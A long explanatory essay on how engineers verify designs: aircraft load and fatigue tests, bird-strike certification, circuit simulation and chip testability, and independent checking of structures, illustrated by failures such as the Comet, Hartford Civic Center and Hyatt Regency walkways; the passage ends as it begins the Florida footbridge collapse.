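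AviationPros' *Boeing 777X's Fuselage Split Dramatically During September Stress Test* describes a 2019 test to ultimate load. Boeing fixed a complete 777X airframe in a rig and covered it with instruments. Weighted pulleys bent the wings upwards by more than 28 feet (8.5 m), about three times as far as they bend in normal flight, while other forces bent the nose and tail down. Boeing also pressurised the cabin, which this test does not normally require. The engineers raised the load in stages and compared the measurements with their predictions. To pass, the structure had to hold ultimate load for three seconds.

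Manufacturers do the limit-load tests first because the aircraft must pass them before it can fly. Flight International reported that Airbus held the A380 at limit load for about 45 minutes while engineers operated the spoilers and ailerons, which a bent wing might jam.

Some manufacturers continue past ultimate load until the wings break. The original 777's aluminium wings snapped at 1.54 times limit load in 1995. Boeing stopped the 787 test at 1.5 times limit load, probably because broken composite wings can release harmful fibres. That is enough for certification, but it leaves the wing's actual strength unknown.

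### Three airliners that fell short

| Aircraft | Where it failed | Load at failure | Share of ultimate load | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A380, 2006 | Wing, between the engines | 1.45 to 1.5 × limit | At least 97% | Strips along the wing's stiffeners |
| 787, 2009 | Joint between wing and fuselage | Just over 1.0 × limit | About 67% | New fittings at 34 places |
| 777X, 2019 | Underside of the fuselage, behind the wing | 1.48 × limit | 99% | Local reinforcement |

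The A380's wing broke as Airbus raised the load from 1.45 to 1.5 times the limit load, according to ATW's *Other News* (2006). The finite-element model had predicted the point of failure to within 3%, AIN (2006) reports, but earlier efforts to save weight had left no margin for error. A design whose predicted strength exactly meets the requirement has only about an even chance of passing, even when the model is that accurate.

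Airbus added reinforcing strips and bolts, which weighed 30 kg per aircraft according to *A380 modification because of the test results*, a forum copy of a trade-press report. The head of Airbus's parent company said the test "will not be redone".

Flight International quoted him as saying that Airbus had enough evidence to prove the wing was good. According to an Airbus engineer cited by Kingsley-Jones, the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had approved the company's approach after reviewing its analysis of the break.

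The 787's problem was more serious. Its wings and fuselage are mostly carbon-fibre composite, and 17 long rods called stringers stiffen the upper skin of each wing. In a May 2009 test, the layers of composite began to separate at the ends of the stringers just above limit load. In *Dreamliner deferred*, Gates reports matching damage on the fuselage side of the wing joint. According to Aerospace Testing International, the finite-element models had not predicted the damage because forces did not pass through the joint's titanium fasteners as the designers intended. Boeing blamed manufacturing, but insiders said the design was at fault.

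Boeing cancelled a first flight planned for June, cut the stringer ends to a new shape and installed the 34 fittings. It then repeated the limit-load test in November, and the modified airframe passed the ultimate-load test in March 2010.

On the 777X, compression buckled and tore the aluminium skin under the fuselage, and the escaping air blew out a door. An FAA engineer told reporters that the result barely counted as a failure. The engineer expected Boeing to compare its measurements with its models, strengthen the weak area and prove by analysis that this covered the missing 1% of the required load. Boeing kept the details secret, so outsiders cannot tell how far above the required 1.5 times the maximum expected load its models had put the strength of that area. The aircraft was still waiting for certification in November 2026, when Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* reported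 that another delay was likely.

It was reasonable to approve the A380's repair by analysis because the model had been nearly right about the original wing. The 787's model had been wrong about how the joint behaved, so Boeing needed a new test of the repair.

### Fatigue tests

A structure that survives one very large load may still crack after thousands of ordinary ones. In a fatigue test, hydraulic jacks push and pull an airframe through simulated flights, while pumps repeatedly pressurise the cabin. Boeing put a 787 through 165,000 simulated flights between 2010 and 2015, 3.75 times its design life of 44,000. An aircraft making the average of 600 flights a year would take 73 years to reach that design life.

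Boeing reports that it found no fatigue in the 787's composite structure. It published this finding while rejecting claims that the aircraft was structurally unsound. The finding comes from test structures rather than from every aircraft on the production line. From 2020 to 2022, Boeing largely stopped deliveries to inspect and correct joins that might not have met its specifications.

Fatigue tests can also change how airlines maintain an aircraft. After Airbus found unexpected fatigue in the wing of an A380 test airframe, it asked airlines to inspect the main internal beams after six years in service as well as after 12, according to Airport Technology.

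### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. On 10 January 1954 one broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline grounded its Comets, modified them to guard against fire and other suspected causes, and resumed flights in March. On 8 April another broke up south of Naples, killing 21.

Cabin fatigue had seemed unlikely because de Havilland had tested for it. The Comet flew so high that its cabin pressure had to be 8.25 pounds per square inch above the pressure outside. The company had loaded a front section of fuselage to twice that pressure to prove its strength. It later used the same section for a fatigue test, and it withstood about 18,000 applications of pressure in all before cracking at the corner of a window. The two lost aircraft had made only about 1,290 and 900 flights.

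Investigators at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough put another Comet's fuselage in a tank of water. To simulate flights, they pumped water in and out of the cabin while jacks bent the wings. Water hardly compresses, so a burst releases little energy and leaves the evidence largely intact. The cabin tore open from the corner of a window after about 3,060 flights, of which about 1,230 were real. Wreckage recovered off Elba also had a fatigue crack, near the corner of an opening in the cabin roof.

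The high pressure in the strength test had made de Havilland's specimen last longer. Suppose that normal pressure causes a stress of 300 newtons per square millimetre at a window corner, and that the metal there stretches permanently at 350. These are illustrative figures, and real metal behaves less simply:

| Highest pressure before the flights | Stress at the corner if the metal did not yield | Actual stress | Stress left after release | Peak stress on later flights |
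|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 300 | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| 1.33 × normal, as in each Comet's factory test | 400 | 350 | −50 | 250 |
| 2 × normal, as in the specimen | 600 | 350 | −250 | 50 |

At twice normal pressure, the small area at the corner stretches permanently, but the metal around it does not. When the pressure falls, the surrounding metal springs back and squeezes the corner, leaving it in compression (the minus sign). Each later flight adds 300, but most of that cancels the compression. Cracks grow mainly when tension pulls them open, so they grew much more slowly in the specimen than in the aircraft that carried passengers.

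Manufacturers now use separate airframes for strength and fatigue tests. But even a specimen that had never been overloaded could have misled de Havilland, because fatigue life varies so much between airframes. The Comet tested in the tank lasted more than three times as long as the one lost near Naples.

### A dry fuselage and a damp one

Boeing's fatigue test of the 737 involved no such overload, but its specimen also differed from some aircraft in service. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) reports that the company pressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the design goal, without producing major cracks. In 1988 an 18-foot length of fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines 737 in flight, killing a flight attendant.

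That aircraft was 19 years old and flew short routes in Hawaii's warm, salty air. Poor bonding had let salt water between the metal sheets, where corrosion strained the rivets. Many tiny cracks then grew along a row of rivets and suddenly joined up. The test fuselage was new, properly bonded and dry, because engineers believed the number of pressurisations was what mattered. Boeing had also checked that a tear would stay small by driving blades into a pressurised fuselage, and it did stay small, but a row of cracks behaves differently from a single cut.

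### What a run of successes can prove

Even with perfectly realistic tests, it takes a great many successes to prove that failures are rare. If each trial has a probability p of failure, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that is still compatible with the results, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
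- p ≈ 3 ÷ n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small

After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. To show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure. Downer (2017) points out in *The Aviation Paradox* that a billion hours is over 114,000 years. Three billion hours is about 342,000 years, so even with 1,000 copies running day and night, the test would take about 342 years. Engineers therefore test the components and use redundancy calculations to estimate the reliability of the whole system.

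For a single successful wing test, the formula gives (1 − p) = 0.05, so the wing's chance of failure could be as high as 95%. The test is still convincing because engineers know from smaller tests and factory inspections that wings of the same design have similar strength. A wing 10% weaker than one that held 1.5 times limit load can still hold 1.35 times limit load.

A test of 165,000 simulated flights on one airframe also does not count as 165,000 independent trials. The formula assumes a constant failure rate, but fatigue failure becomes more likely as an airframe ages, and testing one airframe cannot show how much others vary.

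### Which bird, and how fast?

Aloha's fuselage is an example of what philosophers call the *problem of relevance*, the difficulty of knowing that a test resembles real use in every way that matters. John Downer, a sociologist of technology, examines this problem through engine tests in *Epistemological Chicken* (2009).

To test a new engine, engineers mount it on an outdoor stand, run it at high power and fire dead birds into it from a compressed-air cannon. Under the rules Downer describes, the engine must withstand one four-pound bird (eight pounds for very large engines), a volley of eight 1.5-pound birds, and a volley of sixteen three-ounce birds. It fails if it catches fire, throws blade fragments through its casing or cannot be shut down. After the volleys of smaller birds, it must also keep at least 75% of its power and run for five minutes.

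Critics dispute many of the choices behind this test:

- *Which bird?* The rules specify weight but not species. After an engine swallowed a cormorant in 2004, the airline explained the heavy damage by saying that cormorants are meatier and have more bones than some other birds.
- *How many?* One airliner left 430 dead starlings on a runway in Dallas. The rules required no volley of large birds, although Discover describes a test in which General Electric fired four geese together at an engine without breaking a front fan blade.
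- *How fast?* The cannon fires at 200 knots, roughly an aircraft's speed at take-off and landing, but aircraft may fly at 250 knots at low altitude. The FAA replies that 200 knots puts more stress on the critical part of the blade. The pilots' association calls that an unproven assumption.
- *Where does it hit?* If two birds strike the same blade, the FAA may consider the result unrepresentative and pass a damaged engine. An undamaged engine may fail if the birds miss the intended spot.

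Engineers can reply that a test need not copy reality if it is severe and repeatable. A test with a real bird represents only a strike by that particular bird. *Measurement of Artificial and Real Bird Impact*, a NASA study, notes that birds differ and that an irregular object is hard to launch the same way twice. A standard artificial bird would make it easier to compare engines and to tell whether a design change had helped.

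This reply is convincing for wings, since a wing that can bear 1.5 times a load can also bear 1.2 times that load. It is less convincing for bird strikes, because nobody can rank all possible strikes from mild to severe. If the FAA is right about speed, a faster bird can do less harm than a slower one. An engine that passes the test is therefore not guaranteed to survive every strike that seems milder.

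Downer accepts that engines routinely swallow birds without trouble, and that no efficient engine could withstand a flock of large geese. Other scholars object that engineering aims at usefulness, and that most technology works most of the time. Downer replies that "most of the time" is not enough for a system that must almost never fail. The objection is strong for the shelf bracket, where an occasional failure is tolerable, but much weaker for a claim that a system will fail only once in a billion hours.

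### Certification by analysis

Manufacturers would like to replace more of these tests with simulation, an approach called *certification by analysis*. American and European rules already allow structural analysis without a test, but only for kinds of structure for which experience has shown the method to be reliable. *Simulation Based Certification*, from the German aerospace research centre DLR, reports that most evidence still comes from physical tests, though the digital share is growing. *Rotorcraft Certification by Simulation and Analysis*, by Padfield, van 't Hoff and colleagues (2026), is a book-length guide to the principles and practice for helicopters.

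DLR tried the approach on the flaps of the Airbus A320 and included certification authorities in the team. In Aviation Week's *DLR Sees Certification By Analysis Helping To Mature Technology Sooner* (2026), DLR's Markus Fischer says the virtual results agreed with test results. This is encouraging, but the A320 is a familiar aircraft and those test results already existed.

Fischer does not expect tests to disappear, and says engineers will need more of them at first to gain trust in the models. Simulation can cover many more combinations of load and speed than a test programme can, which helps engineers choose the few cases to test physically. *Accelerating Aircraft Verification and Certification through an Integrated Virtual and Physical Testing* (2026) also treats the two methods as complementary, because each can miss problems, and says that carefully comparing models with test data is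 a key difficulty.

Fischer hopes the approach will help new technologies mature sooner by letting engineers explore ideas that would be too expensive to test. But engineers also have the least experience to base their models on when a technology is new. A manufacturer relying on analysis alone would have approved a wing joint for the 787 that began to separate at two-thirds of the required load.

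## Circuit simulation and designing chips so that they can be tested

Chip designers depend on simulation much more than aircraft manufacturers do. Before a factory can make one chip, it needs a set of *masks*, the plates used to project the circuit's pattern onto the silicon. For a chip made with 3-nanometre technology, these cost tens of millions of dollars, according to Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*. A prototype would also reveal little by itself because, as Tuma (2024) points out in *Circuit Analysis and Optimisation*, nobody can probe a connection deep inside a circuit of millions of tiny transistors. Designers therefore simulate a chip thoroughly before manufacture, and add circuits whose only purpose is to let the factory test each copy afterwards.

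### How a circuit simulator works

Most circuit simulators descend from SPICE, a program that the University of California, Berkeley, began developing in 1971. A simulator calculates the voltage at every *node*, or point where components meet. Take a transistor that switches on and raises the input of the next gate from 0 towards 1.8 volts. The transistor behaves roughly like a resistor of 1,000 ohms, and the input like a capacitor, a small store of charge, of C = 10⁻¹² farads. The simulator finds the voltage v between them like this:

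1. *Write an equation for each component.* The resistor carries (1.8 − v) ÷ 1,000 amperes. The capacitor takes in C times the rate at which v rises.
2. *Conserve current.* Charge cannot pile up at a node, so the two currents must be equal.
3. *Divide time into steps.* Over a short step h, the rate of rise is about (new v − old v) ÷ h. The equation becomes C × (new v − old v) ÷ h = (1.8 − new v) ÷ 1,000.
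4. *Solve and repeat.* With steps of 0.1 nanoseconds, v is 0.164 volts after one step and 0.312 after two.

The current through a transistor is not proportional to the voltage. eCircuit Center's *SPICE Algorithm Overview* describes how SPICE handles this. The program guesses the voltages, replaces each curve of current against voltage with a straight line that fits it near the guess, solves the resulting equations, and uses the answer as its next guess. It stops when the answers hardly change. Suppose 1.8 volts drives current through 1,000 ohms into a diode that carries 10⁻¹⁴ × (e^(v/0.025) − 1) amperes at v volts. From a first guess of 0.650 volts, the program gets 0.640, then 0.637, then 0.637 again.

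Time steps cause errors much as a coarse mesh does. In the resistor and capacitor example, the results after one nanosecond are:

| Method | Step (nanoseconds) | Voltage | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in step 3 | 0.1 | 1.106 | 2.8% |
| As in step 3 | 0.05 | 1.122 | 1.4% |
| Trapezoidal, which averages the currents at the start and end of each step | 0.1 | 1.138 | 0.05% |
| Exact | | 1.138 | |

Some methods also suppress oscillations that would occur in the real circuit. Analog Devices' *SPICE Differentiation* (2015) describes an audio amplifier that oscillates because one capacitor is too small. The simulator PSpice showed the amplifier as stable, although shorter time steps made its result nearly correct. Analog Devices makes a competing simulator, LTspice, and chose an example that favours LTspice, but it published the circuit, so anyone can repeat the comparison.

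### Why the models are accurate

A chip contains a huge number of components but only a few kinds, all made in the same factory. The factory can therefore build test transistors, measure them, and fit equations that apply to every design it will manufacture. Tuma stresses that a simulation is only as good as these equations.

*Device Details*, which the American chip factory SkyWater has published for anyone to use, compares the equations that model the factory's transistors with its electrical tests. One small transistor is meant to run at 1.8 volts, and its model is valid only up to 1.95. The model gives a current of 3.512 milliamperes, close to the test target of 3.510 and within the allowed range of 3.039 to 3.981. But the model's typical switching voltage is 0.645 volts, below the allowed minimum of 0.661, which suggests a mistake in either the model or the table.

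*Design rules* restrict designers to what the factory has measured. SkyWater's *Summary of Key Periphery Rules*, for instance, requires n-wells, the areas of treated silicon that hold one type of transistor, to be at least 0.84 micrometres wide and 1.27 micrometres apart. Software checks the whole layout against the rules before anyone makes a mask. Without such limits, a circuit might depend on effects that no model includes, as some circuits produced by artificial evolution have.

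Another advantage of digital circuits is that each gate pushes its output back close to 0 or to the full voltage, so small voltage errors do not build up from gate to gate. SPICE is too slow to simulate a whole processor, but this property lets engineers use it to measure the delay of each type of gate, then use a faster program to add up the delays along every path through the chip.

### Fast chips and slow chips

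Transistors from the same factory still vary. Engineers allow for this by simulating *process corners*, the extreme combinations of transistor speed that the factory might produce. Chips use two types of transistor, so there are usually five cases: both typical, both fast, both slow, and one of each type fast while the other is slow. SkyWater gives these delays for an inverter, the simplest gate, and the longer paths follow by multiplication:

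| Delay in picoseconds | Typical | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| One inverter | 31.8 | 24.7 | 44.1 |
| Path of 20 inverters | 636 | 494 | 882 |
| Path of 2 inverters | 64 | 49 | 88 |

Suppose the chip's clock ticks every 800 picoseconds. Each memory element needs its input to arrive in time for the next tick and stay steady for 55 picoseconds after it. A typical chip meets both requirements. In a slow chip, the signal on the long path arrives 82 picoseconds late. In a fast chip, the signal on the short path changes too soon, 49 picoseconds after the tick. Slowing the clock would fix the slow chip but not the fast one, because the early change and the 55-picosecond requirement are both measured from the same tick.

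Delays also depend on temperature and supply voltage. Combining five corners with three temperatures and three voltages gives 45 cases. The factory may later make some wafers deliberately fast or slow to test whether real chips work at the same extremes.

### How often the first chips work

Most new chip designs still need changes after the factory has made the first chips. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents who worked on such chips reported *first-silicon success*, meaning that the first version was fit for production. The figure was 14.4% in 2024. Siemens had earlier reported about 30% for the previous two decades and 24% in 2022.

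The long decline is hard to measure because the survey changed how it recruited people in 2024, according to Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026), though the last two surveys used the same method. With 320 respondents on such projects in 2026, chance would move a result of 5% by only two or three percentage points. But many of them were designing processors and AI accelerators, which are especially complex, so the average chip may do better. Siemens also sells software for this kind of checking, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

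Logic errors remain a major cause of redesigns, while the transistor models are seldom the main trouble. Respondents also blamed power, timing, clocks, security and *firmware*, the software built into the chip. A circuit with a logic error behaves as its designers drew it, but the drawing itself is wrong. Simulation can try only a tiny sample of the possible situations, since 300 memory elements, each holding 0 or 1, have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Designers can prove that some properties hold for all combinations, but only properties that somebody thought to write down. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) warns that every block of a chip can pass its checks, including such proofs, and the product can still fail when the blocks interact. Checking already takes about half of project time.

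### Reaching the inside of a finished chip

Even when the design is right, a speck of dust can ruin an individual chip, so the factory tests every copy. Engineers usually plan these tests around the *stuck-at fault*, an imaginary defect that holds one connection permanently at 0 or 1. For example, an AND gate should output 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, so setting both inputs to 1 reveals an output stuck at 0. Three of the four possible input combinations (1 and 1, 0 and 1, 1 and 0) are enough to reveal any single stuck-at fault on the gate.

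The gate being tested may be thousands of connections away from the nearest pin. The tester needs to be able to set the gate's inputs from outside the chip, which is called *controllability*, and to determine its output from outside, which is called *observability*.

A 32-bit counter, for example, starts at zero and adds one at each tick of the clock, so its top bit first becomes 1 after 2³¹ ticks, or about 2.1 billion. At 100 million ticks a second, a tester would wait 21 seconds to check that one bit. With a 64-bit counter, the wait would be almost 3,000 years.

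Designers solve this with a *scan chain*. They put a small switch in front of each memory element, so that in test mode all the elements form a single line and pass their contents along it. The tester can then check the counter's top bit in 65 ticks:

1. In test mode, feed in a 0 for the top bit and 1s for the other 31, which takes 32 ticks.
2. Return to normal mode for one tick. The counter adds one, the carry runs through all 31 lower bits, and the top bit should become 1.
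3. Return to test mode and read out all 32 bits, which takes another 32 ticks. The result should be a 1 followed by 31 zeros.

The same method works for any logic between memory elements, whatever the chip is for, so software can generate the tests. A large chip has many chains that load at the same time. Loading a million memory elements would take a million ticks with one chain, but only a thousand ticks with a thousand equal chains.

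### Self-test and boundary scan

In *built-in self-test*, circuits on the chip perform most of the test. One circuit generates a long series of nearly random inputs, and another compresses the outputs into a short number, the *signature*, for comparison with that of a good chip. If errors are random, a faulty chip's 32-bit signature will match by accident about once in four billion cases. Random inputs are poor at finding some faults, however. An AND gate with 32 inputs outputs a 1 only when all of them are 1, which also happens about once in four billion random inputs, so designers add connections to control such gates directly. The self-test can be repeated after the chip has left the factory, for example each time a driver starts a car.

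*Boundary scan* applies the idea to circuit boards. As boards became more crowded, testers could no longer reach every joint with a probe. IEEE 1149.1, a standard first published in 1990, puts a memory element beside each pin of a chip and links these elements in a chain. Engineers usually call it JTAG, after the group that developed it. To test a soldered connection, the tester loads a 1 at a pin of one chip and reads the pin at the other end, then repeats this with a 0. Each chip needs only four extra pins to support these tests.

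### How many bad chips pass

Engineers measure how thorough a set of tests is by simulating the chip with one fault at a time and recording which faults the tests detect. MCADCafe's *Fault Simulation* defines *fault coverage* as the number of detected faults divided by the number of detectable faults, so the measure excludes faults that no test could detect.

The Williams-Brown formula relates coverage to the share of bad chips that reach customers. Suppose a chip has n possible faults, each with the same small probability p. The *yield* Y, or share of chips with no fault, is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the tests cover a fraction T of the faults, a chip passes when it has none of those, which has a probability of (1 − p)^(Tn) = Y^T. Among the chips that pass, the good share is Y ÷ Y^T, so

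bad share = 1 − Y^(1−T)

With a yield of 50%, 10,000 chips include 5,000 good ones. At 95% coverage about 5,176 pass, and the extra 176 are bad, which is 3.4% of those shipped. Other cases are:

| Yield | 95% coverage | 99% coverage | 99.9% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.4% | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

*Economics*, from a UMBC course on chip testing, describes more than 500 bad chips per million as unacceptable for commercial products. If half the chips manufactured are good, meeting this limit requires tests with about 99.93% fault coverage.

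The formula assumes that all faults are equally likely and independent, and that stuck-at faults represent real defects well. Real defects tend to cluster, which can change the prediction considerably. *Quality models and Yield analysis* (Tahoori, 2010) gives the example of a Motorola processor with 96.6% coverage, for which the simple formula predicts 14,454 bad chips per million. An alternative that allows for clusters predicts 17,849 if each faulty chip has one fault, but only about 2,600 if each has three on average, because a chip with several faults is easier to detect.

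Real defects also include touching wires and transistors that switch too slowly, which may not behave like stuck connections. MCADCafe describes experimental results as "the only justification (but a good one)" for relying on stuck-at coverage. The true share of bad chips is also hard to measure. According to UMBC, customers do not return every failed chip, they damage some of those they do return, and it takes about a year to collect enough data.

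### Faults that passed the tests

In January 2011 Intel stopped shipping a support chip for its new processors, about three weeks after computers containing it went on sale. The designers had applied too high a voltage to a transistor with a very thin insulating layer. Current leaked through this layer, and the leak could grow with age until four of the chip's six disk connections became unreliable. Intel expected this to affect 5 to 15% of the chips within three years, and estimated the cost of repairs and replacements at $700 million. The chip had passed both Intel's and the computer makers' tests. A stuck-at test could not have caught the flaw, because the circuit worked when it was new. Running chips hot and at high voltage ages them faster and can expose such flaws, but only if the test lasts long enough and stresses the right part.

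Two generations of Intel desktop processors, released in 2022 and 2023, began crashing in customers' computers. In 2024 Intel traced the instability to a clock circuit that aged too quickly at high voltage and temperature. The processors' control code had sometimes requested too much voltage, and some motherboards exceeded Intel's recommended power settings. Intel issued new control code and extended the warranty by two years, but the new code could not repair damaged processors. Testing the silicon alone would not have been enough, because software helped determine the voltage it received.

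Other faulty processors keep running and give wrong answers without warning, a problem called *silent data corruption*. In 2021 Meta's engineers described a processor core that calculated 1.1⁵³, rounded down to a whole number, as 0 instead of 156, though it got 1.1⁵² right. A program used the result as the size of a file, and data went missing. Google's engineers reported a few faulty cores per several thousand machines. Alibaba's tested more than a million processors and found about 360 faulty ones per million. That is within UMBC's limit of 500 per million, but at that rate a data centre with 100,000 processors would have about 36 faulty ones.

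One faulty processor core at Google made an error when encrypting data and a matching error when decrypting them. The data came back correct when the same core decrypted them, but as gibberish on any other core. Running a calculation on two different processors catches such errors but doubles the computing required, so data-centre operators mostly rely on testing their machines repeatedly and duplicate only critical work.

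### The price of access

Scan chains take up space. If memory elements occupy 30% of a chip's logic and the switches make each of them a sixth larger, the logic grows by 5%. The switch also adds roughly one gate's delay to every path, which slows a path of 20 gates by about 5%. Someone who can use the chain to read every memory element can also read a secret encryption key. Manufacturers can permanently disable the chain after the factory tests, but then they cannot use it to find out why a chip later failed.

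Aircraft designers face a similar choice when they add panels that let mechanics inspect the structure. A small round hole in a wide sheet under tension triples the stress at its edge, so it needs reinforcement, which adds weight. Without access, damage can stay hidden, as corrosion did between the bonded sheets of the Aloha 737. Many aircraft systems also test themselves, partly because certification rules restrict failures that could go unnoticed.

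Structures have no real equivalent of the scan chain. Engineers can park loaded lorries on a bridge and measure how it bends, but they cannot put a chosen stress on one weld without loading the rest of the bridge. A severe test can also change the structure, as the high-pressure test of the Comet's fuselage did. By contrast, a tester can load new patterns into a chip millions of times with almost no effect on the next result.

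## Independent review and control of design changes

Builders cannot test most bridges and buildings to failure, so they rely heavily on a second engineer to find mistakes before construction starts. Many firms do this review in-house. STRUCTURE magazine (2014) recommends that a senior engineer review the contract documents of every project, to provide "a second set of experienced eyes".

### How a second engineer checks a design

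The method that takes the least work is to read the first engineer's calculation line by line. This catches arithmetic errors, wrong units and misread code clauses. But the reader follows the first engineer's reasoning and tends to see only the failure modes that engineer considered. For example, someone who reads the calculation for the shelf bracket's arm will confirm the stress of 150 newtons per square millimetre but may not consider whether the screws could fail.

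Repeating the calculation with separate software can also reveal a faulty program, a coarse mesh or a mistyped number. It helps much less if the checker copies the first engineer's loads and supports. If both models of the bracket have a rigid wall, both will predict too little sag.

The most thorough method is to work out the loads, failure modes and strengths from scratch, using only the drawings and the requirements. This also catches differences between the calculation and the drawing. Suppose the designer calculated the stress for an arm 8 mm thick, but the drawing shows 6 mm. The stress is then 40,000 ÷ (25 × 36 ÷ 6) ≈ 267 newtons per square millimetre, and the steel bends permanently. Someone who checked only the designer's calculation would see 8 mm and approve it. The drawback is that the checker has to repeat much of the design work.

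All three methods miss mistakes in the information everyone receives, such as a wrong soil report or the wrong wall in the bracket's drawing. Suppose 100 designs contain one mistake each. In 10 of them the mistake is in the shared information, where no checker finds it. Each check finds 80% of the other mistakes still present. One check leaves 28 mistakes, two leave about 14, and three leave about 11. A fourth would find less than one more.

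### More checking for riskier bridges

Britain introduced certificates for the design and checking of road structures in the 1970s, after bridges failed in several countries, according to Designing Buildings' *Design and Check Certificates*. The rules sort structures into four categories. The table is based on the 2025 version of *CG 300 Technical approval of highway structures*, which National Highways, the company that runs England's main roads, has since withdrawn.

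| Category | Typical structures | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Standard designs with a single span under 5 m | Another engineer, who may belong to the design team |
| 1 | Standard designs with a single span of 5 to 20 m | Another engineer, who may belong to the design team |
| 2 | Everything not in the other categories | A separate team, which may belong to the same organisation |
| 3 | Any span over 50 m, unconventional designs, movable bridges, post-tensioned concrete, critical parts that are hard to inspect | A team from a separate organisation, which the approval authority must accept |

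The authority can depart from the limits and move a structure up or down after considering the consequences of failure, the complexity of the design and the structure's lifetime cost.

For most structures above category 0, the designer and the authority first agree in writing on the loads, the ground conditions and the methods of analysis. The checker, not the authority, reviews the calculations. The checker builds separate models and may not exchange calculation sheets with the designer. If the two cannot resolve a disagreement, they must tell the authority immediately. The authority must accept the certificates before construction can start, and a further certificate for the finished work before the public can use the structure.

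The designer and checker may still compare results as they go. This is practical, but a checker who gets an unexpected answer may then look for the mistake only in their own work. Both also start from the same agreed criteria. The checker can challenge these, but a mistake in them that nobody notices will affect both calculations.

The approval becomes invalid if the design departs from the agreed criteria, or if the builder wants to put up the bridge in a way that would leave different stresses in it. It remains invalid until the authority accepts a revision. The approval also expires after three years if construction has not begun.

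### What the failure surveys found

*Human and Organizational Factors Influencing Structural Safety* (Ren, 2024) gives an estimated chance of collapse below 1 in 100,000 per building per year, and cites many studies that identify human error as the main cause of structural failures.

The best-known survey is by Matousek and Schneider, who studied 800 cases of damage in 1976. *Design of Safe Timber Structures* (Frühwald, Serrano and colleagues, 2007) summarises the results. Matousek and Schneider traced 37% of the errors to planning and design, 35% to construction and 5% to use. The rest had other or mixed origins. In 68% of the cases, people had ignored, misjudged or underestimated the influence that started the damage. In another 22%, they had considered it and accepted the risk.

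Matousek and Schneider also judged that the next person to handle the work would have caught about a third of the errors in time by reading it carefully, and that extra checks would have revealed roughly another half.

Another investigation, by Walker, sorted failures by what could have prevented them. Larger safety factors would have helped in only 10% of cases. Walker attributed the other 90% to gross errors that checking and supervision could reduce, although this group includes sabotage and natural catastrophes, which a design check would seldom prevent. In 36% of all cases, the main cause was a poor understanding of the loads or of how the structure would behave. Serious mistakes in calculations and drawings accounted for only 7%, so a checker who only repeats the arithmetic would miss most causes of failure.

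In *Structural unsafety revealed by failure databases*, Terwel, Boot and Nelisse compared 741 Dutch cases from three sources. On average, the main cause was in design in about 35% of cases and in construction in 30%, close to the results from 1976. But the share for design was 15% in newspaper reports and 61% in a confidential reporting scheme. Newspapers mainly report mistakes that nobody caught, whereas most reports to the scheme concerned mistakes found before they did any damage, often while the structure was still on paper.

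These surveys cannot measure how well checking works because they rely on incomplete reports and do not compare checked designs with similar unchecked ones. Researchers who know how a structure failed may also overestimate how easily a checker would have noticed the problem. And a design check cannot find every error, because a structure may not be built as drawn. When roof trusses fell in a Finnish exhibition hall in 2003, the first joint to fail had only 7 of the 33 steel dowels shown in the drawings.

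### Hartford: a computer model trusted over a sagging roof

The roof of the Hartford Civic Center, an arena in Connecticut, was a frame of steel bars measuring about 91 by 110 m. Its engineers had relied on a computer analysis, which let them use less steel. After the builders assembled the frame on the ground and lifted it into place, it sagged about twice as far as the analysis had predicted. When the builders reported this, the engineers replied that such differences were to be expected. Workers also found that the frame had bent too far for the panels around its edge to fit.

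The roof collapsed under snow on 18 January 1978, five years after it was finished. About 5,000 people had left a basketball game there some six hours earlier, and nobody was hurt.

Engineers hired by the city found that some of the bars had buckled. The designers had assumed that other bars braced them at mid-length, but the bracing did not work along the edges of the roof. A slender bar that is free to bow over twice the length buckles at a quarter of the load. The investigators calculated that the worst bars were overloaded by 852%.

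A second engineer who made the same assumption about the bracing would have confirmed the original result. The measured sag did not depend on that assumption, and years before the collapse it showed that something in the model was wrong.

### The Hyatt Regency: a connection nobody recalculated

On 17 July 1981 two walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City. Górski and Skowronek's *Reliability Based Optimization* reports that 114 people died and 200 were seriously injured.

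The walkways hung one above the other from steel rods. In the engineers' drawing, each rod ran from the ceiling through a beam of the upper walkway and down to the lower one, with a nut under each beam. The steel fabricator found the long rods awkward to make and replaced each with two shorter ones. One held the upper beam from the ceiling, and the other held the lower walkway from the upper beam. If each walkway puts a load P on its beam at that point, the nut under the upper beam carries:

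- P with one long rod, because the lower walkway hangs from the rod
- 2P with two short rods, because the lower walkway hangs from the upper beam

The National Bureau of Standards found that the original connection would have had about 60% of the strength that the city's building code required. It would probably still have held the crowd that evening. The design change doubled the load on the connection, leaving it with about 30% of the required strength. The engineers approved the fabricator's drawings without calculating whether the new connection was strong enough, and nobody had calculated the strength of the original either.

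Part of the lobby roof had fallen during construction in 1979 because a connection failed. The engineers then reviewed the lobby's structure but did not calculate the strength of the walkway connections.

Late changes often cause problems. Frühwald's *Analysis of structural failures in timber structures* attributes 12.5% of timber failures to alterations on site. In Maastricht in 2003, five balconies collapsed and killed two people after a column had been moved for appearance and the lowest slab made thinner to save money. According to Terwel and colleagues, builders had noticed cracks in that slab and added a steel support. A court fined the responsible engineer €22,500 for not checking the detail properly and not investigating the cracks.

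### The Florida bridge: a reviewer who left out the joints

On 15 March 2018, an unfinished footbridge at Florida International University fell onto a road in Miami. It killed one bridge worker and five people in vehicles, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019).

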